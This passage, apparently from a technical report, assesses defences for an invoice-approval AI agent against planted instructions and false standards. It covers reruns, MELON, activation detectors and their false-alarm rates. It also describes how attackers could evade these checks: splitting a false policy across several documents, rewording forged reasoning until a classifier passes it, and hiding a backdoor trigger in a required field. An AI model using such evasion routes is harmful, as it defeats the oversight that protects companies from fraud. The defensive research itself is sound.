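The company could add a third set of runs in which harmless text of the same length replaces the paragraph. This would make the comparison more informative, because an invoice with a missing paragraph may look incomplete, which could itself make the agent cautious. If the agent then approves 4 of 20 invoices, the content of the paragraph explains most of the effect. If it approves 17, the agent was probably cautious because the invoice looked incomplete.

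A small difference wouldn't show that the paragraph is harmless either. If the paragraph raised approvals from 4% to 10%, the company would need about 280 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. An increase of that size could still be worthwhile for a fraudster who sends hundreds of invoices.

### Reruns against planted instructions

Researchers have tested reruns on deliberate attacks, but mainly on attacks that try to make an agent do something new. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) rerun the agent after removing the user's request instead of the suspect text. The agent sees everything its tools have returned and a neutral instruction, such as to summarise the content. If it still tries to take the same action as in the original run, the tool results probably prompted that action, not the user's request.

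On a benchmark with 629 attack cases, four kinds of attack succeeded against GPT-4o an average of 16.1% of the time without a defence and 0.24% with MELON. The extra run roughly doubled the cost. With MELON, GPT-4o completed 68% of ordinary tasks, down from 80%. MELON also wrongly flagged 9 of 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues count these as real security risks, but a company may have good reason to ask an agent to apply a policy in an attached file.

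MELON compares only the agent's actions, so it can miss attacks that achieve their aim through the agent's reply rather than a tool, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. Such attacks made up 73% of the 66 that got through across three models.

Rerunning the agent without the user's request would probably also miss a planted standard of judgement. A paragraph defining "recent" changes as those made in the past two days contains no order to pay anyone. Without the request, the agent would summarise the paragraph and stop, so there would be no matching payment to detect. Removing the paragraph and keeping the request, as in the forty runs, suits this attack better.

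Some newer defences examine what caused an agent's action. *CausalArmor* (2026) measures how much an agent's next action depends on each piece of untrusted text by leaving that piece out. *AttriGuard* (2026) argues that defences should test whether outside content caused an action, because attackers can reword an instruction until it no longer looks like one. Both target planted instructions. CausalArmor looks for outside text that overrides what the user wanted, so it could miss a false standard that doesn't.

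### Can a measurement change what it measures?

Many interpretability experiments alter a model's text or activations and observe what happens. The model may respond to the alteration itself, which would make the experiment a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) at Brown University had gpt-oss-20b add three-digit numbers step by step and changed a digit in one step. Across the steps they tested, the next number followed the changed digit only 39% of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the final total, it copied an altered total about half the time and otherwise gave the original. This suggests that the model often didn't need the written steps.

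The researchers then examined one step where the model followed the changed digit 21.1% of the time. They fixed the model's attention, which controls how much it draws on each earlier token, to patterns recorded from unedited runs. The rate rose to 73.3%. With patterns from other edited runs, it was 14.7%. The model seems to detect the altered digit and draw on it less, so the simple edit understated the step's normal importance.

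Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane reached the opposite conclusion in their lookup experiments, where text edits seemed to overstate how much the model relied on its steps. The two results are compatible, because a model can easily check a short sum but can't check a made-up name. Together, they suggest that no single correction would turn the effect of an edit into a measure of how much the model normally relies on its steps.

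The Brown result comes from a very simple task, and most other steps showed the pattern less clearly. Kang and colleagues suspect that similar effects occur on harder problems. The shift in attention might also help reveal tampering, but they didn't test it as a detector, and a model might react the same way to its own mistakes.

This objection applies most directly to methods that alter the model. CRV replaces parts of Llama before analysing it, and the altered model may not behave exactly like the original. Reading activations doesn't disturb a run, but researchers still need to intervene to show that the signal affects the answer. The objection applies less to resampling, because the model continues from text it wrote itself. It matters little for a clean-context rerun, because the company wants to know whether the text changes the decision, not how.

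### Access, cost and adaptation

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Tested on deliberate manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | The full trace, and an open model to read it | One extra reading per trace, after training | No, only on unfaithful reasoning |
| CRV | The model's weights and trained substitute parts | Too high for routine use | No, only on wrong steps |
| CIE-Scorer | The same as CRV | About half of CRV's memory | No, only on unfaithful reasoning |
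| Activation shifts in *Readable Before Actionable* | The model's weights | Needs examples of hijacked and resisted runs | Yes, on planted commands |
| Resampling | The ability to continue a trace from any point | About 100 runs per sentence | No, though *Thought Branches* used planted hints |
| MELON | Ordinary access to the model | About double | Yes, on planted commands |
| Clean-context reruns, as in the invoice example | Ordinary access to the model | 40 runs in the example | Not in this form |

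Customers of closed models can use only the last two methods. The others require activations, the full trace or a way to restart the model partway through its reasoning, and usually only the provider has these.

Resampling every sentence takes a lot of compute. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Generating 100 continuations per sentence, each about half the length of the trace, takes roughly 30 million tokens per trace. That may be acceptable when investigating a serious fraud, but not when checking every invoice.

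False alarms are the main problem for the activation detectors. Suppose VERITAS detected tampering as well as it detects unacknowledged hints, catching 85% of tampered traces and wrongly flagging 15% of clean ones. If one trace in 1,000 had been tampered with, only about one alarm in 177 would be real.

Reruns are more practical if the company uses them selectively. In the earlier example, 5,000 of 100,000 invoices had a changed bank account, including all 100 tampered ones. The company could rerun only the approvals among these 5,000, once each, after removing all free text from the invoice. At the approval rates from the forty runs, the agent would approve 735 of the honest invoices and 90 of the tampered ones, so the company would need 825 reruns. The second run would flag about 625 of the honest invoices and 77 of the tampered ones. Only about one in nine flagged invoices would be tampered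 with, but under the company's instructions, a person should check recent account changes anyway.

An attacker who knew about this check could plant the same false policy in both the invoice and an earlier email. Removing either one would leave the other in place, so the agent would still approve the payment and each document would seem harmless. The company could remove two documents at a time, but ten documents make 45 pairs to try. It is simpler to leave out everything an outsider could have written and add back only what the decision requires. This doesn't help against a reasoning backdoor whose trigger is in a required field, such as the supplier's name, because every rerun would include the trigger. Rerunning the decision on an unrelated model might help in that case.

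Attackers can adapt to activation detectors as well. VERITAS uses an open model to check finished text, so an attacker who obtained the classifier could reword a forged step until it passed. None of the studies of VERITAS, CRV or CIE-Scorer tested attackers who tried to avoid detection.
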